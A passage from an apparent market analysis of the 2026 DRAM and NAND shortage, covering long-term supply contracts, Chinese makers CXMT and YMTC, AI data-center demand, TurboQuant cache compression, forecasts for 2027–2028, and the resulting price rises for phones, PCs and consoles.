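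Timing may explain part of the gap, because Counterpoint could be counting capacity that is not yet in full production. Micron, like SK hynix, also finds it easier to sign long contracts if customers expect a shortage.

Despite the big increase in capacity, Hwang thinks long-term agreements make even a gradual fall in prices unlikely until at least about March 2028. Customers have already claimed much of the new output through these agreements. Micron had signed 26 by the end of September, up from 16 in June, and customers had committed to more than 75% of its 2027 output. SK hynix says its DRAM is effectively sold out through 2029.

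SK hynix's claim combines signed contracts with purchases customers are still discussing. Hwang warns of double ordering in the server market, and if that is happening, some of the purchases under discussion could disappear. The forecast also ends at about the time the new fabs will begin producing in volume, so it doesn't rule out a glut in late 2028 or 2029.

### CXMT and YMTC

Two Chinese companies are expanding outside this system of agreements. CXMT, based in Hefei, makes DDR4 and DDR5 for PCs and servers, as well as low-power DRAM for phones. It is also trying to enter the HBM market. YMTC, based in Wuhan, makes NAND flash and solid-state drives. Counterpoint ranks YMTC third in the world by volume.

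CXMT's share of branded DRAM revenue rose from about 3.5% in the second quarter of 2025 to 9.5% a year later. TrendForce's industry figures imply total DRAM revenue of about $155 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so CXMT's sales were nearly $15 billion. That is almost as much as Micron's revenue from all its products in fiscal 2023. It is also more than three times the 29.5 billion yuan (about $4 billion) that CXMT hoped to raise when it filed to list its shares in December 2025. Counterpoint notes that CXMT's margins are improving too.

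High prices are therefore funding a new competitor's expansion, even as the three large makers use contracts to protect themselves. We can estimate the effect with the formula for the open-market price. Suppose a 100-unit market is in balance, with half of it under contract and a demand elasticity of 0.5, and CXMT then increases its output from 10 units to 15. The extra five units are 5% of the whole market but 10% of the part without contracts. The open-market price would have to fall by about 20% for buyers to take them.

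Security concerns will keep some Western customers from buying Chinese memory, but Chinese production still increases the supply available to them. When a Chinese phone maker switches to CXMT, it needs less DRAM from Samsung, which then has more to sell elsewhere.

The large makers' response to CXMT's growth could do more to restart price competition than CXMT's own output. Micron aims to keep its share of the world's memory bits steady. The large makers can't all hold their shares while CXMT's grows, and each one that tries will add supply. Their contracts may even make them more willing to compete on price, since a maker with a price floor on half its output can tolerate low prices on the other half for longer.

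U.S. export controls restrict CXMT's access to advanced chipmaking equipment, which makes it harder for the company to match its rivals' bits per wafer. Its less efficient factories can still earn good profits at 2026 prices. They would be among the first to lose money in a glut, though Chinese government support could keep them running, as creditor banks kept Hynix in business in 2008.

### Are the makers holding back supply on purpose?

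The suspicion has a good historical basis. Samsung, Hynix and other makers pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing DRAM prices between 1999 and 2002. Samsung paid a $300 million fine and Hynix $185 million, while Micron avoided one by cooperating with prosecutors. The conspiracy did not prevent a bust in 2001, when the industry's DRAM revenue fell by more than half.

In 2018, American consumers sued the three large makers for allegedly limiting supply together. An appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case in 2022. Under U.S. law, plaintiffs need evidence that competitors agreed to restrain output, not just that they did so at the same time, because each company might have had its own reasons to be cautious. The price-fixing lawsuit that Micron was facing in June 2026 has to meet the same standard.

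Samsung has told investors that it wants to limit the risk of oversupply. This alone is weak evidence of collusion, since any company that had lost billions in 2023 would want the same.

Burch offers a different theory, that OpenAI may be cornering the memory supply to stop people from running AI models on their own devices. She calculates that OpenAI planned to buy 10.8 million wafers a year from Samsung and SK hynix, but needed only about 3 million for its Stargate data centers. The 10.8 million figure assumes that OpenAI would buy 900,000 wafers every month. That would have been about 69% of the two companies' combined capacity in February 2026, so OpenAI can't have been buying anywhere near that many during the current shortage. A South Korean presidential adviser had spoken of 900,000 wafers "in 2029", without making clear whether he meant per month. If he meant the whole year, OpenAI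 would be buying far less than Burch thinks it needs.

Burch does identify some idle capacity. Memory makers normally sell old equipment to smaller producers when they upgrade their lines, but the South Korean companies stored working machines because they feared U.S. retaliation if the machines reached firms with links to China. They reduced supply deliberately, though apparently not to raise prices.

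The makers show little sign of leaving their own modern fabs idle. SK hynix sped up production at M15X, according to Edaily's report on the company's second-quarter call. With operating margins of 80%, it would give up a great deal of profit by running a finished line below capacity. Micron blames slow growth on long construction times, permits and a lack of skilled workers, according to moomoo's *Micron Q3 FY2026 earnings conference call*. These explanations serve Micron's interests, but its slow progress in Idaho makes them believable.

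Lack of money is certainly not holding back new capacity. SK hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders in 2026, roughly twice its capital budget. According to TrendForce, its rule is to keep capital spending in the mid-30s as a percentage of sales, averaged over three years. Its 2026 budget is only about a fifth of its sales in the first nine months of the year. That low share is partly by design, because the three-year average makes spending lag behind sales in a boom. But it also means SK hynix could afford to build more for 2029 and 2030, even if no amount of money would produce many more chips in 2027.

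The clearest case of deliberate restraint is in the makers' publicly announced building plans. Asked in October about the danger of oversupply, SK hynix said it would put up buildings early, open cleanrooms in stages, and add machines and output according to demand. Micron described a similar plan at the UBS conference. Both are keeping the option to leave floor space empty in 2028 and later, though neither is withholding chips it could make now.

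This could make the cycle milder. M15X will have gone from an open cleanroom in October 2025 to full capacity in about 14 months, whereas a new fab on a new site can take five years. Makers with empty buildings can wait until they know more about demand, which shortens the delay that causes the swings in the cobweb model. But the same buildings would let every maker expand at once if prices stayed high. Once a company has paid for the shell, filling it is worthwhile if the added revenue covers the cost of buying and running the machines. A maker that left its floor space empty would also risk losing customers to one that didn't, which is how the game of chicken began in 2007.

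## Could AI demand fall short, and what do forecasters expect?

AI demand could disappoint memory makers even if AI companies keep growing, because a small gap between supply and demand can change memory prices sharply. TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026) puts the 2026 DRAM shortage at only 1–2%, yet forecasts that contract prices for server DRAM will rise by about 270% that year. Most forecasters expect DRAM to stay scarce through most or all of 2027, but they disagree about 2028. Even the largest price drop for which any of them gives a figure would probably leave prices above the cost of production.

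### What memory demand now depends on

AI companies' demand for memory equals the computing they install multiplied by the memory each unit of computing needs. How much they install depends largely on the budgets of four companies, which need revenue or outside finance to keep spending.

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Together they plan to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. They expect to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely.

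Revenue is growing quickly too. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the third quarter, and revenue from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, rose 48% (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. But these figures cover all cloud services, and some customers are AI developers spending investors' money. The Next Web's *The AI boom broke the memory market* says AI developers have used hundreds of billions of dollars of venture capital and still have to find a way to make a profit.

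Financing looks like the weakest of these supports. The four companies' combined twelve-month free cash flow fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, and in the third quarter Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more cash than they generated. To raise capital spending from about $730 billion to $1 trillion a year, the four would have to earn or borrow another $270 billion a year, more than four times their remaining free cash flow. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors "We can fund this plan", but Amazon's shares fell about 7% after those results and Alphabet's fell almost 13%. Both companies had also missed revenue forecasts, so spending was only part of the reason.

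Estimates of memory's share of this spending vary widely. Deloitte puts it at about 30% of hyperscalers' data center investment in 2026 and 36% in 2027. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) puts it at 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

The 68% figure is hard to believe. Google put about 65% of its third-quarter infrastructure investment into servers and networking equipment, and that included processors and other hardware as well as memory. TrendForce also expects total spending to rise by 50% in 2027. If memory's share rose from 47% to 68%, the cloud companies would have about 9% less to spend on everything else, even though TrendForce expects server shipments to grow by more than 17% that year.

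Even on Deloitte's figures, memory is expensive enough for buyers to want to use less of it. TrendForce suggests that cloud companies could put fewer memory modules in each server, choose AI chips with less HBM, or use chips with a model's architecture built into the circuits. So far they have mostly done the opposite. The amount of HBM in each AI server is still increasing, and new designs use more CPUs.

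### How demand could weaken

A spending cut by the large cloud companies would do the most damage. The Bank of Korea estimated in October that such a cut could leave South Korea's exports as much as $100 billion below earlier forecasts (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). The country was on track to export more than $1 trillion of goods in 2026. However, the companies have signed contracts that would make a sudden cut difficult. At the end of September, Google alone had $924 billion in purchase commitments for equipment, energy and other needs.

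Smaller buyers such as neoclouds, cloud companies that specialize in AI, have less protection because they rely heavily on outside finance. In *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*, 권 (2026) reports that Samsung executive Kim Yong-kwan told investors in November that their money troubles were unlikely to threaten AI's growth because neoclouds make up only about 8% of the market. If he meant the memory market, that share could still matter, because losing a quarter of it would cut total demand by 2%, as much as TrendForce's estimate of the entire DRAM shortage.

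Delays could also reduce demand temporarily, even if nobody cancels a project. A server needs processors, power and a building as well as memory, so a shortage of any one of them reduces the need for the rest. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because other companies delivered data center capacity late. Elon Musk warned in November that delays in starting up data centers could leave the AI industry needing hundreds of billions of dollars in extra working capital. A delayed project will still need memory later, but memory makers' new fabs may open in the meantime.

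China had a shortage of this kind in late 2026. Its cloud companies could not get enough AI processors, already had some excess stock, and were slow to make money from AI. They cut their 2027 orders, first for server DRAM outside their long-term agreements and then for solid-state drives. North American cloud companies quickly bought the DRAM. They also ordered more drives, but not enough to make up for the Chinese cuts, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어*.

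NAND prices are therefore likely to fall before DRAM prices. In July, TrendForce expected NAND supply to ease in the second half of 2027. By November, it expected NAND contract prices to fall by 0–5% in the first quarter of that year, and prices for all NAND products to be falling from the second quarter. NAND output will grow 25–30% in 2027, while phone and PC makers reduce the storage in each device. These price declines are expected despite record spending on AI, though a 5% fall from very high prices is far from a bust.

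North American buyers may also be ordering more than they need, as many buyers did during the pandemic. Some consumer DRAM buyers have already stopped buying and are using up their stocks. On 27 November, the spot price of an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip fell about 1% to $42.71. That was still 55% above October's contract price, so spot prices would have to fall much further before regular buyers could use them to demand a discount.

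### TurboQuant and more efficient software

Google's TurboQuant is a method for compressing the key-value cache, the working notes that a language model keeps during a conversation. The model stores two sets of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word) to avoid recalculating them, so the cache grows as the conversation gets longer. TurboQuant rotates each set of numbers at random, which spreads the information evenly among them, and then rounds each number to one of a few levels. Its developers reported in 2025 that about 3.5 bits per number gave the same quality as the usual 16.

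The percentage of memory saved depends on the cache's share of the total. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, needs 140 gigabytes for the parameters, which TurboQuant doesn't change. If the model has 80 layers that each keep 2,048 numbers per token, a conversation of 100,000 tokens adds a cache of about 33 gigabytes, or 7 after compression. Compression then reduces total memory by 15% with one such conversation, from 173 to 147 gigabytes, and by 55% with ten at once, from 468 to 212.

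Investors and retailers reacted in spring 2026 as if TurboQuant would end the boom. Memory shares fell and shops cut DDR5 prices, according to Zuhair's *AI Giants Are Entering Into Years-Long Memory Contracts*. The retail cuts are odd, since TurboQuant doesn't reduce the memory a home PC needs. PC Gamer's *TrendForce says DDR5 RAM kit prices have fallen sharply* adds that the price of one popular kit had already been fluctuating between about $515 and $657 since February.

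The largest buyers did not seem worried. SK hynix was in the final stages of negotiating a three-year DDR5 contract with Microsoft, worth tens of trillions of won, according to a Korean report that Zuhair quotes. TrendForce called the retail fall a short-term adjustment by consumers and noted that contract prices had held firm. Contract prices then rose substantially in the second quarter.

Some people argue that compression could even increase demand for memory, because people use more AI when it gets cheaper. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

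Whether this happens with memory depends on how much the total cost of AI falls. Suppose software halves the memory needed for each task, and memory is 30% of the cost. If nothing else changes, the task becomes 15% cheaper. Use would have to double just to keep memory demand where it was, which would be a very strong response to a 15% cut in cost.

The argument is stronger if compression also saves processor time. AI processors often wait for data from memory, so a smaller cache lets each one serve more users. If the whole cost of a task halves, use only has to double in response. That is much more plausible for a new technology, but the saving will vary by task.

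In the short run, buyers will probably use any memory they save, because they are still short of computing capacity. Meta provides some evidence. It expects to make its Muse AI more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and in the same quarter it raised the lower end of its 2026 spending forecast. Efficient software poses a greater risk later, when new fabs are open and users may have no backlog of work for the spare memory.

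### Why memory shares fell in summer 2026

Memory makers' shares fell from late June to late July 2026, while their profits were exceptionally high. In early July, Chen (2026) wrote in *How long can memory's AI-driven boom last?* that the three large makers' results would have seemed unlikely two years earlier. Wang reported that fears of a glut had stalled the rally by 21 July.

The doubts lasted well beyond the summer. On 28 October SK hynix reported a record quarterly operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62.1 billion), yet its shares remained just over 50% below their mid-year peak. Ganglani attributes this to fears that construction bottlenecks and poor returns would slow AI spending, whereas in July investors had also worried about supply.

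A chipmaker's shares can fall sharply even if no one expects it to lose money. Suppose a company earns $100 a year during a boom and $20 a year afterwards, and investors discount future profits by 10% a year. If they expect the boom to last five years, the company is worth about $503. If they expect it to last only two, the company is worth about $339, or about a third less.

Leverage can make such a fall larger. Many South Korean investors buy shares with borrowed money or through funds that double a share's daily gains and losses. Such a fund with $100 of assets has $200 invested in, say, SK hynix. If the shares fall 10%, its assets shrink to $80 and its investment to $180. The fund then has to sell $20 of the investment to bring it back to twice its assets. Lenders also force borrowers to sell when their shares are worth too little relative to the loan.

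So the summer fall in share prices is good evidence that investors had become less confident about how long high profits would last. It is much weaker evidence about the chance of a bust, because some of the selling was unrelated to expectations for memory prices. Investors had also already been wrong about TurboQuant that year. And share prices swung sharply both ways, with SK hynix's rising 10.9% on the day of its October results.

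### How forecasts for 2026 turned out

Forecasters badly underestimated the boom. In September, TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) forecast a "slight undersupply" in 2026. A month later, the firm's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised the forecast for fourth-quarter growth in conventional DRAM prices from 8–13% to 18–23%. TrendForce later reported that prices had risen 45–50%.

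Its revenue forecasts had the same problem. TrendForce's *AI Architecture Evolution to Drive Memory Market to New Revenue Peak* (2026), from January, put 2026 DRAM revenue at $404.3 billion. TrendForce (2026) raised that to $618.7 billion in May. Its November figures imply about $680 billion, 68% more than its January forecast.

The forecast of "slight undersupply" was fairly accurate about quantities. TrendForce's own estimate of the shortage in 2026 is 1–2%, though this probably understates the original gap, since high prices had already led some phone and PC makers to buy less. But the forecast didn't account for how much buyers would pay to avoid going without memory. A forecaster could similarly be right about the size of a surplus in 2028 and still be very wrong about the price.

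Forecasts for 2027 are not much closer together. In August, Gartner (2026) expected total memory revenue of $1,075 billion. TrendForce's November forecasts for DRAM and NAND add up to about $1,569 billion, 46% more, even after TrendForce lowered both. Its new DRAM forecast of $1,150 billion was still 27% higher than its May forecast.

### Forecasts for 2027 and beyond

TrendForce became more cautious about DRAM during the second half of 2026. In July it expected the shortage to get worse in 2027 and prices to keep rising. On 18 November it forecast price increases of 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3–8% in the second and 0–5% in each of the last two, EconoTimes reported. Together, these would raise prices by 8–31% over the year. On 27 November it published two scenarios, and prices fall in 2028 in both.

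The Chinese business news report *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (第一财经, 2026) summarizes the firm's reasons. Companies in the supply chain were reviewing their plans for 2027 and 2028 because U.S. policy might slow data center construction and Nvidia might change how it helps finance neoclouds. *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (すまほん!!, 2026), from a Japanese technology site, adds that new U.S. export rules could reduce Asian demand.

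| Date | Forecaster | Interest | Reasoning | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | DIGITIMES (Wang) | Sells technology news and research | Makers are expanding to meet record AI spending | Possible DRAM glut by 2028 |
| July 2026 (data) | Deloitte | Advises chip and data center companies | Fabs take three to five years, and hyperscalers keep buying | Tight supply until 2029 or 2030 |
| Mid-2026 | IDC, in The Next Web | Sells market research | New fabs take at least three years | No relief before 2028 |
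| October 2026 | SK hynix | Sells memory and wants long contracts | Contracts and talks cover its DRAM output through 2029 | Shortage through 2030 |
| October 2026 | Samsung, in 권 | Sells memory and wants long contracts | New fabs and equipment take time | Shortage through 2028 |
| September and November 2026 | Counterpoint | Sells market research | Customers have claimed much of the new output in advance | Stable prices from mid-2027, with a gradual fall unlikely until about March 2028 |
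| November 2026 | TrendForce, base case | Sells market research to makers and buyers | Supply keeps growing while server growth slows | Flat DRAM prices in late 2027, falling from early 2028 |
| November 2026 | TrendForce, bear case | As above | Buyers cut orders and use up stocks, and neoclouds cut spending | Falling DRAM prices from late 2027, faster in 2028 |
| By December 2026 | GF Securities | Broker serving investors | Three scenarios, with the middle one most likely | DRAM price halves in 2028, or falls 75% in the extreme case |

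TechRadar's *Ready for a return to 'pre-AI pricing' with RAM?* reports the GF Securities forecast. Its dollar figures, a peak of $16 per gigabyte in 2027 and $8 in 2028, look low, since a 2-gigabyte DDR5 chip cost about $60 on the spot market in November, or $30 per gigabyte. The percentage falls are easier to compare with other forecasts.

SK hynix and Deloitte forecast the longest shortages, while most research firms expect the market to turn in 2028. Samsung may privately agree with the research firms. Tech4Gamers' *Memory Makers Expect Shortages To Last Only Until Late 2028* relays a Korean newspaper report that Samsung's internal projections show a DRAM downturn in late 2028. This is weak, second-hand evidence, but it is close to Samsung's public forecast, and the company has little reason to distort projections made for its own use.

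Forecasters disagree mostly about demand. On supply, TrendForce, IDC and the makers all expect the new fabs to add little before 2028. Deloitte expects the new capacity later, in 2029 or 2030, although Micron and SK hynix plan to start production at several sites in 2027 and 2028. On demand, Deloitte's forecast assumes that hyperscalers keep buying. TrendForce assumes that server shipments will grow more slowly in 2028, whereas SK hynix points to the memory its customers have agreed or are negotiating to buy.

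A fairly small difference in demand growth could decide who is right. Suppose supply is 2% short of demand in 2027, at 98 units against 100. Supply then grows 22% in 2028, to about 120 units. If demand grows 25%, the shortage widens to about 4%. If demand grows 15%, there is a surplus of about 4%. Demand could therefore grow faster than in most recent years and still leave makers with too many chips.

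### Would a fall in price be a bust?

For a bust, meaning prices at or below the cost of production, prices would have to fall much further than in most of these forecasts. In mid-2026, memory that Micron sold for $100 cost it about $15 to make. If the price halved, as in GF's base case, the gross margin would still be about 70%. If it fell 75%, the margin would be about 40%. The price would have to fall about 85% to reach the cost of production, and slightly more from the higher prices of late 2026.

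TechInsights also expects profits to stay high. It forecasts that the three large makers will generate $1.3 trillion in free cash flow from DRAM from 2026 to 2028, with only about $300 billion of that in 2026. The other $1 trillion would have to come in 2027 and 2028, which would be difficult if there were a bust before 2029.

The Next Web takes the possibility more seriously. Drawing on an article in The Register, it argues that makers are financing enormous fabs on the assumption that AI demand will keep growing. If demand disappoints just as those fabs reach full production, the result could be "a bust to end all busts". The price of a standard DRAM chip fell 75% in 2008 alone, after falling through most of 2007, so a fall of 85% is less extreme than it sounds.

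The surplus needed for such a fall depends on how buyers respond to price. With half the market under contract and an elasticity of 0.5, the formula for the open-market price gives a surplus of about 21%, which would probably require both a cut in AI spending and a large increase in supply. But the same formula gives a price rise of only about 8% for a 2% shortage, far less than the rise in 2026. If buyers are as reluctant to take extra memory in a glut as they were to go without it in the shortage, a much smaller surplus could bring open-market prices down to cost.

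## What does the shortage cost consumers and other industries?

A memory kit for a PC cost about five times as much in August 2026 as a year earlier, and phones, laptops and consoles also cost more. People who buy cheap devices are losing the most. IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall by two-thirds between 2025 and 2027. Makers of cars and medical equipment can usually afford the higher prices, but they can't finish their products without the chips.

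### Memory prices in the shops

Burke and colleagues averaged the prices in a sample of product listings and found that a 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit cost about 4.6 times as much in September 2026 as in September 2025, a rise of 363%. They also found increases of 294% for 32-gigabyte DDR4 kits, 137% for 2-terabyte NVMe drives (the fast solid-state drives in most new PCs) and 183% for 2-terabyte drives of the older SATA type.

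They say the price of a 4-terabyte Samsung drive rose 254%, from $390 in 2024 to $1,100, but that increase is 182%.

Prices from PCPartPicker, a site that compares PC parts, support the DDR5 figure. Tom's Hardware's *Memory prices climb 500% in 12 months* lists the site's average prices for August 2025 and August 2026. Across four speeds of 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit, the average rose from about $104 to $501, or 384%. Two 64-gigabyte kits rose by 473% and 485%.

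Averages of listings show what sellers ask, which can be well above what a careful shopper pays. Tom's Hardware's *32GB of DDR5 now costs $375 minimum* warned in mid-2026 that prices fluctuated too much for averages to be reliable. In August the average DDR5-6000 kit cost 46% more than the cheapest one:

| Date | 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Average, 6000 speed | $108 | Tom's Hardware, from PCPartPicker |
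| August 2026 | Average, 6000 speed | $572 | Tom's Hardware, from PCPartPicker |
| August 2026 | Cheapest, 6000 speed | $392 | Tom's Hardware |
| September 2026 | Cheapest, 6000 speed | About $395 | BottleneckPC |
| November 2026 | Cheapest, 6000 speed | About $485 | BottleneckPC |
| Late November 2026 | Average, all kits | About $675 | Pritchard |
| 5 December 2026 | One Corsair kit, 6000 speed | $570 | MemRadar |

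The autumn figures come from smaller sites. BottleneckPC's *Best RAM Deals November 2026* (2026) found that prices barely changed just before Amazon's Black Friday sale, though the site earns commission when readers buy. *RAM Prices in 2027* (Pritchard, 2026) gives the highest average and adds that prices were still rising.

The Corsair kit was 10% cheaper on 5 December than 30 days earlier, according to MemRadar's *CORSAIR Vengeance RGB DDR5 32GB 6000MHz CL38 Price History*. This is weak evidence that the shortage is easing, because the same kit also sold for $749 at some point in the first five days of December. Its price was 41% higher than in December 2025, a much smaller rise than 363%, mainly because memory was already expensive by then. One-year increases will therefore look smaller from now on even if prices stay the same.

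Retail prices may rise further. At November's spot price of about $60 for a 2-gigabyte DDR5 chip, the chips for a 32-gigabyte kit would cost $960, well above the price of the finished kit. Sellers are presumably using chips they bought earlier or under contract, which they will have to replace.

### Phones

IDC has changed its phone forecast several times in 2026. In August, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) predicted the steepest annual fall in shipments on record and an average phone price of $581. IDC's December forecast was slightly better for 2026 but much worse for 2027, according to *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026).

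| IDC forecast made in | Shipments in 2026 | Average price in 2026 | Shipments in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | −12.9% | $523 | +1.9% |
| August | −16.7% | $581 | About −3% |
| December | −14% | About $585 | −12.6% |

The third quarter partly explains the better figure for 2026. Smartphone shipments fell a record 22% to 255.3 million, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026), but in August IDC had expected a 27.2% fall for the second half of the year. Some people may have bought early to avoid the next price rise, which would leave fewer buyers for 2027.

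IDC now expects phone makers to ship 953 million phones in 2027, down from 1.27 billion in 2025, and expects the average price to be $682. Buyers would then spend about 13% more in total than in 2025 and get 25% fewer phones.

All of that decline is in phones under $200. Makers shipped 533 million of them in 2025, and IDC expects about 180 million in 2027, down from an earlier forecast of 285 million, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026). Shipments of phones above $200 would rise from about 737 million to 773 million.

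This makes the rise in the average price misleading, because the average goes up when cheap phones disappear, even if no phone changes price. IDC's figures imply an average of about $455 in 2025. Suppose phones under $200 sold for $130 on average, an invented figure. They made up 42% of shipments, so the other phones must have averaged about $690. In 2027 phones under $200 will make up only 19% of shipments. If the average price in each group stayed the same, the overall average would rise to about $585, more than half the way to IDC's $682. This calculation doesn't fully separate price increases from the loss of cheap phones, since a phone that goes from $190 to $210 also leaves the cheap group.

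The price of a similar phone will therefore probably rise less than the average price. IDC expects every major brand to raise prices by 10–30%. But buyers with only $150 to spend may not find a phone they can afford.

### Why cheap devices suffer most

A cheap phone needs a certain amount of memory to work at all, and its maker pays about as much per gigabyte as the maker of an expensive one, or more. Popal and colleagues put the rise in memory and storage costs at over 300% in a year, which means they roughly quadrupled. If a $100 phone contained $15 of memory and storage, those parts now cost $60, and the extra $45 is almost half of the phone's price. If a $1,000 phone contained $60 of them, they now cost $240, and the extra $180 adds 18%. (The starting costs are invented, but the pattern holds for any phone where memory is a large share of the price.)

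A maker that earns a few dollars on a $100 phone can't absorb an extra $45 in costs. It has to stop making the phone or raise the price, often beyond what its customers can afford. Shipments of phones under $100 fell by almost 60% in the second quarter of 2026. Buyers of expensive phones in rich countries can often spread the cost over several years without interest.

Manufacturers can also keep the price the same and reduce the memory. iTiger's *IDC Forecasts 11.3% Drop in Global PC Shipments for 2026* gives the example of a phone that used to have 12 gigabytes of memory and 256 of storage and might now have 8 and 128 for the same price. Average prices don't reflect this kind of increase. Manufacturers have less room to do this with the cheapest phones, which have little memory to spare.

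The damage therefore varies a lot by region. In May, IDC (2026) forecast that phone shipments would fall 23% in the Middle East and Africa in 2026, compared with 6.3% in North America, where 60% of phones shipped in the first quarter cost more than $800. Apple has hardly suffered. In December, IDC forecast that iPhone shipments would fall by only 2.8% in 2027, and Android shipments by 15.8% after a 21.4% fall in 2026.

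IDC's Popal and Jeronimo (2026) wrote in February that phones under $100 had become "permanently uneconomical" because memory prices would stabilize but not return to their old level. I'd treat that claim with some doubt, because it rests on one shortage and IDC's forecast for just the following year changed sharply. In February, IDC (2026) expected phone shipments to grow in 2027, but by December it expected a double-digit fall. A memory bust like those of 2008 or 2023 would make $100 phones profitable again.

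### PCs, consoles and other devices

PCs follow much the same pattern as phones. IDC expects shipments to fall 13.9% in 2026 and another 11.2% in 2027, to 227 million, the lowest total since 2005, according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026). It expects PC prices to rise 15.7% in 2027 and advises people who need a laptop to buy one now, while some models with 16 gigabytes of memory still cost under $500.

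Microsoft raised the price of its Xbox consoles on 1 August 2026, by $100 for models with 512 gigabytes of storage and $150 for those with 1 terabyte, and decided to discontinue the 2-terabyte model. According to the announcement, which Burke and colleagues quote, Microsoft's console memory and storage costs had risen more than 2.5-fold, and it expected them to double again by autumn 2027. The expected doubling looks high next to TrendForce's forecast that DRAM prices will rise by 8–31% in 2027. Perhaps Microsoft has been paying older contract prices that are still below market prices.

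Apple raised prices on most of its Macs and iPads, its HomePod speakers and the Vision Pro headset. Sony raised the price of the PlayStation 5 twice within a year. Nintendo raised the price of the Switch 2, and Amazon raised prices on Kindles, Echo speakers and home routers.

The shortage also keeps some products off the market. Nvidia has reportedly put several new graphics cards on hold because the 3-gigabyte memory chips they need cost two or three times as much as 2-gigabyte ones. A Tom's Hardware article, reposted in the HardForum thread *DRAM Pricing Jumps 50%, Only 70% of Orders Getting Filled*, attributes this to an unnamed source.

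### Are people renting computers instead?

Burke and colleagues argue that expensive hardware pushes people into cloud computing, where they rent computers in someone else's data center. They report that Amazon has publicly said the rising cost of owning hardware will lead more users than ever to consider its cloud services. They go further than Amazon, writing that smaller businesses can no longer afford to upgrade their own servers and have to rent.

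Amazon's statement is about what customers will consider, and as the world's largest seller of cloud computing, Amazon has a clear incentive to tell investors that customers are coming. Tom's Guide's *That's not going to last* reports a related prediction by Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, that people will end up renting their PCs from the cloud, and adds that memory prices are speeding this up. Neither Amazon's statement nor the article is evidence that anyone has switched to the cloud.

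The growth of cloud revenue isn't good evidence either, because it includes spending by AI developers, who would be renting computers whatever memory cost. The fall in PC shipments doesn't show that people are renting, since they can keep their old PCs for longer. Better evidence would be a rise in the number of small firms that rent ordinary, non-AI servers, together with a fall in the number buying their own.

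The economic argument is reasonable, though. Suppose a small firm's server used to cost $10,000, including $3,000 of memory, and renting an equivalent one costs $500 a month. Buying paid for itself after 20 months. If memory quadruples in price, the server costs $19,000 and takes 38 months to pay for itself. A firm that keeps its servers for five years should still buy, if it has the cash, but one that needs a server for only two or three years should now rent. (This leaves out power and maintenance, which make owning more expensive in both cases.)

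The calculation also assumes that the rent stays the same. Cloud companies pay more for memory too, although long-term agreements limit the increase. If the rent rises to $600, the purchase pays for itself after about 32 months. Cloud companies have one lasting advantage because several customers can share the same memory at different times of day, while the memory in an office PC is unused overnight.

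Some firms are still buying their own servers despite much higher prices. Ferreira (2026), in *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%*, reports that server makers have raised prices by up to 45% months after customers signed contracts, and that the cost of some memory-heavy servers has tripled. Financial firms pay anyway because the computing is valuable to them. They are unusual in having plenty of money and good reasons to keep their systems in-house, so a small accountancy firm might well decide differently.

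### What consumers would lose without the cheap phase

The lowest price Tom's Hardware has recorded for a 32-gigabyte DDR5-6000 kit is $72. The boom-and-bust cycle benefited buyers who could wait for a glut to push prices that low.

Suppose a memory kit costs $80 in a glut, $150 in a normal market and $400 in a shortage, and the market spends a third of the time in each state. Someone who buys whenever an old PC breaks pays $210 on average, while someone who can wait for a glut pays $80. If normal markets replaced the gluts and shortages stayed as frequent, the first buyer's average would rise by 11%, to about $233, and the patient buyer's cost would nearly double, to $150.

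But if the cycle ended and the price stayed at $150, the first buyer would save $60 on average, and only the patient buyer would lose. Consumers as a group therefore have little reason to miss the cycle. Burke and colleagues fear a different outcome, in which makers eliminate the low prices and keep the high ones.

Low memory prices have another benefit that is harder to measure. Manufacturers put more memory in ordinary devices without raising the price, and developers write software that uses it. IDC describes the reverse, with manufacturers reducing the memory in phones and PCs.

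Jitesh Ubrani, an IDC research manager, expects PC and tablet prices to ease from 2028 but not to return to their 2025 levels, according to Tom's Hardware's *IDC slashes 2026 PC shipment forecast amid memory shortages*. The figures for memory kits suggest the same. The price of a kit would have to fall by 84% to return from $675 to its August 2025 average of $108. GF Securities' extreme case, a 75% fall in DRAM prices, would bring it only to about $169 if retail prices fell at the same rate. Micron's mid-2026 prices would reach the cost of production after a similar fall of roughly 85%, so consumers would probably need something close to a bust to see 2025's prices again.

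### Cars, medical equipment and telecommunications

Unlike for phone makers, memory is a tiny part of what these industries' products cost. If a $40,000 car contains $50 of memory and the price of memory quadruples, the car costs $150 more to build, or about 0.4% of its price. But a carmaker can't sell a car with a missing chip. In 2021, carmakers stopped production lines and parked unfinished vehicles because they lacked chips that often cost only a few dollars.

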